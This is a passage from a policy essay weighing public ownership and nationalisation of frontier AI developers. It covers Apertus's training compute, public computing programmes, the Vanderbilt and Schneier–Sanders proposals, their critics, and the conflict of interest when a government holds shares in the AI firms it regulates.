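
6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion ≈ 6.3 × 10^24

The computation used to train Apertus was less than two-thirds of the threshold in both the European law and Sanders's bill. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated that xAI used about 5 × 10^26 operations, roughly 80 times as many, to train Grok 4, which came out two months before Apertus.

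The developers gave Apertus standard tests of general knowledge, reasoning and language. Before the final stage of training, which teaches a model to follow instructions, the larger version did about as well on general language tests as a Meta model of the same size from July 2024. The developers also checked Apertus for toxic language, social bias and whether it would answer harmful requests. These checks are reasonable for a chatbot, but Apertus is far too weak to show how a public body would handle agents that can break into other organisations' computers.

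Openness also limits the owner's control after release. Anyone can download Apertus, remove its safeguards and run it privately, so the Swiss institutes couldn't withdraw it the way Anthropic withdrew Fable. This matters little for a model of modest ability, but a public developer that released a frontier model in the same way would be unable to stop people from using it.

Other public models are smaller or depend on private ones. Spain's ALIA project trained a model with 40 billion parameters at the Barcelona Supercomputing Center. Singapore's SEA-LION began as an independent model, but later versions adapt open models from Google, Meta and Alibaba.

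Several governments also lend computing power to researchers. The US National Science Foundation has piloted a national AI research resource since 2024, partly with equipment and services donated by companies. California's SB 53 set up a group to design a public computing cluster called CalCompute, whose report is due by January 2027. Britain's Isambard-AI has about 5,400 Nvidia chips, compared with roughly 200,000 at xAI's first large site in 2025. These programmes could help independent researchers test models, but they give the state no authority over private developers.

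### The Vanderbilt case for public AI

In *The National Security Case for Public AI* (2024), a paper from the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, a research centre at Vanderbilt University, Alex Pascal and Ganesh Sitaraman argue that the American government should build its own AI, with its own computers, models and expert staff. They argue that a government that relies on a few powerful companies for essential technology will pay too much, find it hard to switch suppliers and become vulnerable when the companies' interests differ from its own. Sitaraman, a law professor, also co-wrote *Presidential Regulation*.

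They would combine this with rules for private companies like those for railways and electricity networks. For example, a cloud company might have to serve all customers on equal terms, or stay out of businesses that compete with its customers. Most of these rules are economic regulation, which could make the market fairer without making any model safer. A duty to serve everyone might also make it harder for a developer to refuse a dangerous customer.

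The public staff's expertise would probably do more for safety than the utility rules. The FAA was short of such expertise when it approved the 737 MAX, and a government that had trained large models itself would be better able to question a developer's claims. A public laboratory could also serve as a yardstick, as public power plants once did. It could show what careful testing costs and how long it takes, if its models were close enough to the frontier for a useful comparison.

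### Taking over developers that fail

The security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan E. Sanders go further in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026). They doubt that either company will ever be profitable, because frontier models are very expensive to train and lose most of their value within months, and free models from competitors are close behind. They argue that if investors give up on the companies, the government should turn both into public agencies instead of letting them disappear.

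One proposal would split each frontier AI company in two. Research and product development would work like a national laboratory overseen by Congress. The computing centres would operate like water or electricity utilities, often under local or regional ownership. Researchers would get civil-service pay, and the agencies would stop trying to build AI that replaces people.

The safety argument for public ownership is that public laboratories wouldn't need to impress investors with ever larger training runs, and could decide whether each run was in the public interest. That would remove one reason to hurry, but governments have other reasons. At Hanford, the US government was under pressure to produce plutonium and neglected the people who lived nearby. Private and Chinese developers would also keep competing. The best researchers could leave for better pay, perhaps just when the agencies were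 taking over dangerous systems that those researchers understood best.

The plan exists only as a newspaper article, and it depends on a collapse that hasn't happened. It also conflicts with Senator Sanders's bill, which would bar the fund from rescuing a failing AI company.

### What critics expect from a public owner

Adam Thierer, an analyst at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, has long opposed treating digital technology as a public utility. In a 2012 paper on social media, he argued that utility regulation tends to protect established firms from competition, discourages innovation and threatens free speech when the service carries opinions. In an earlier history of the American telephone system, he blamed government policy for much of AT&T's monopoly. His argument about speech seems even stronger for a state-owned AI model, because officials could influence how it answers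 millions of people's political questions.

Governments already take an interest in those answers, as China's testing standard shows. In July 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models free of what he considered ideological bias. Private developers can still sell different models to everyone else. If the government owned the leading developers, people might have few alternatives.

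David Sacks, formerly Trump's adviser on AI, called Senator Sanders's plan a "stupidity tax" and warned against nationalisation, as Ma (2026) reports in *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*. Other critics quoted by The Center Square predict that the plan would drive AI companies abroad. To prevent this, the bill would treat many companies that move as if they were still American.

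The worry about patronage has the most evidence. By December 2026 the Trump administration had acquired stakes in 41 companies, according to a Cato Institute count in CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. It had negotiated most of them one at a time, without asking Congress. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a research group, warned that such deals could look like cronyism, even though they might secure important supplies. In November Nvidia's board reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive after Trump personally contacted its members. The government owned no Nvidia shares at the time, so a president can evidently influence a company without a public stake, but a large one would give him another way to reward allies.

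Slower innovation is a weaker objection to public ownership if the aim is safety, since more time for testing could be useful, but it becomes serious if less careful developers elsewhere take the lead.

### Shareholder, customer and regulator

Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute likens a government that owns shares in the firms it regulates to a referee with a personal stake in the teams. The Commerce Department is already close to this position. It made the Intel deal, controls chip exports, suspended Anthropic's Fable, and runs the centre that tests frontier models. The government is also a large customer of AI companies, and the Pentagon has fought Anthropic over the terms on which it can use Claude.

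If a government owned shares in an AI developer, regulating that developer strictly would cost the public money. Suppose the government owns 5 per cent of a developer worth $1 trillion, and withdrawing an unsafe model would cut the company's value by a tenth. The withdrawal would cost the public $5 billion, or $50 billion if the government owned half. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) makes a similar point, that even a 2 per cent stake would give the government a financial reason to help these companies grow. The government could also favour its own developer over a safer competitor when awarding contracts.

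One remedy is to put the shares in a separate fund whose managers have no part in regulation or purchasing. Norway's oil fund, which Sanders cites as a model, also limits its stake in any listed company to 10 per cent, according to TAG24. His own fund would hold five times that share. The bill requires the commission to publish its votes every quarter, bars commissioners from working for the companies for five years after they leave office, and rules out bailouts. But the president who nominates the commissioners also directs the departments that regulate and buy AI, so the separation would be incomplete.

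The other remedy is to give publicly owned developers no exemption from liability or safety rules. Sanders's bill would shield the fund's directors from some lawsuits, but it wouldn't stop victims from suing the company. Nationalisation would make this remedy harder to apply. People can sue the federal government only where Congress has allowed it, and the main law allowing such suits excludes many policy decisions. States generally can't regulate federal agencies without Congress's consent, so California's and New York's AI laws might no longer apply to a nationalised OpenAI.

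A law that nationalised a developer would have to state which safety rules still applied and let victims sue. It would also need to give an outside inspector the power to stop a model, because public power plants and water utilities broke environmental rules more often than private ones, even when a regulator oversaw them.
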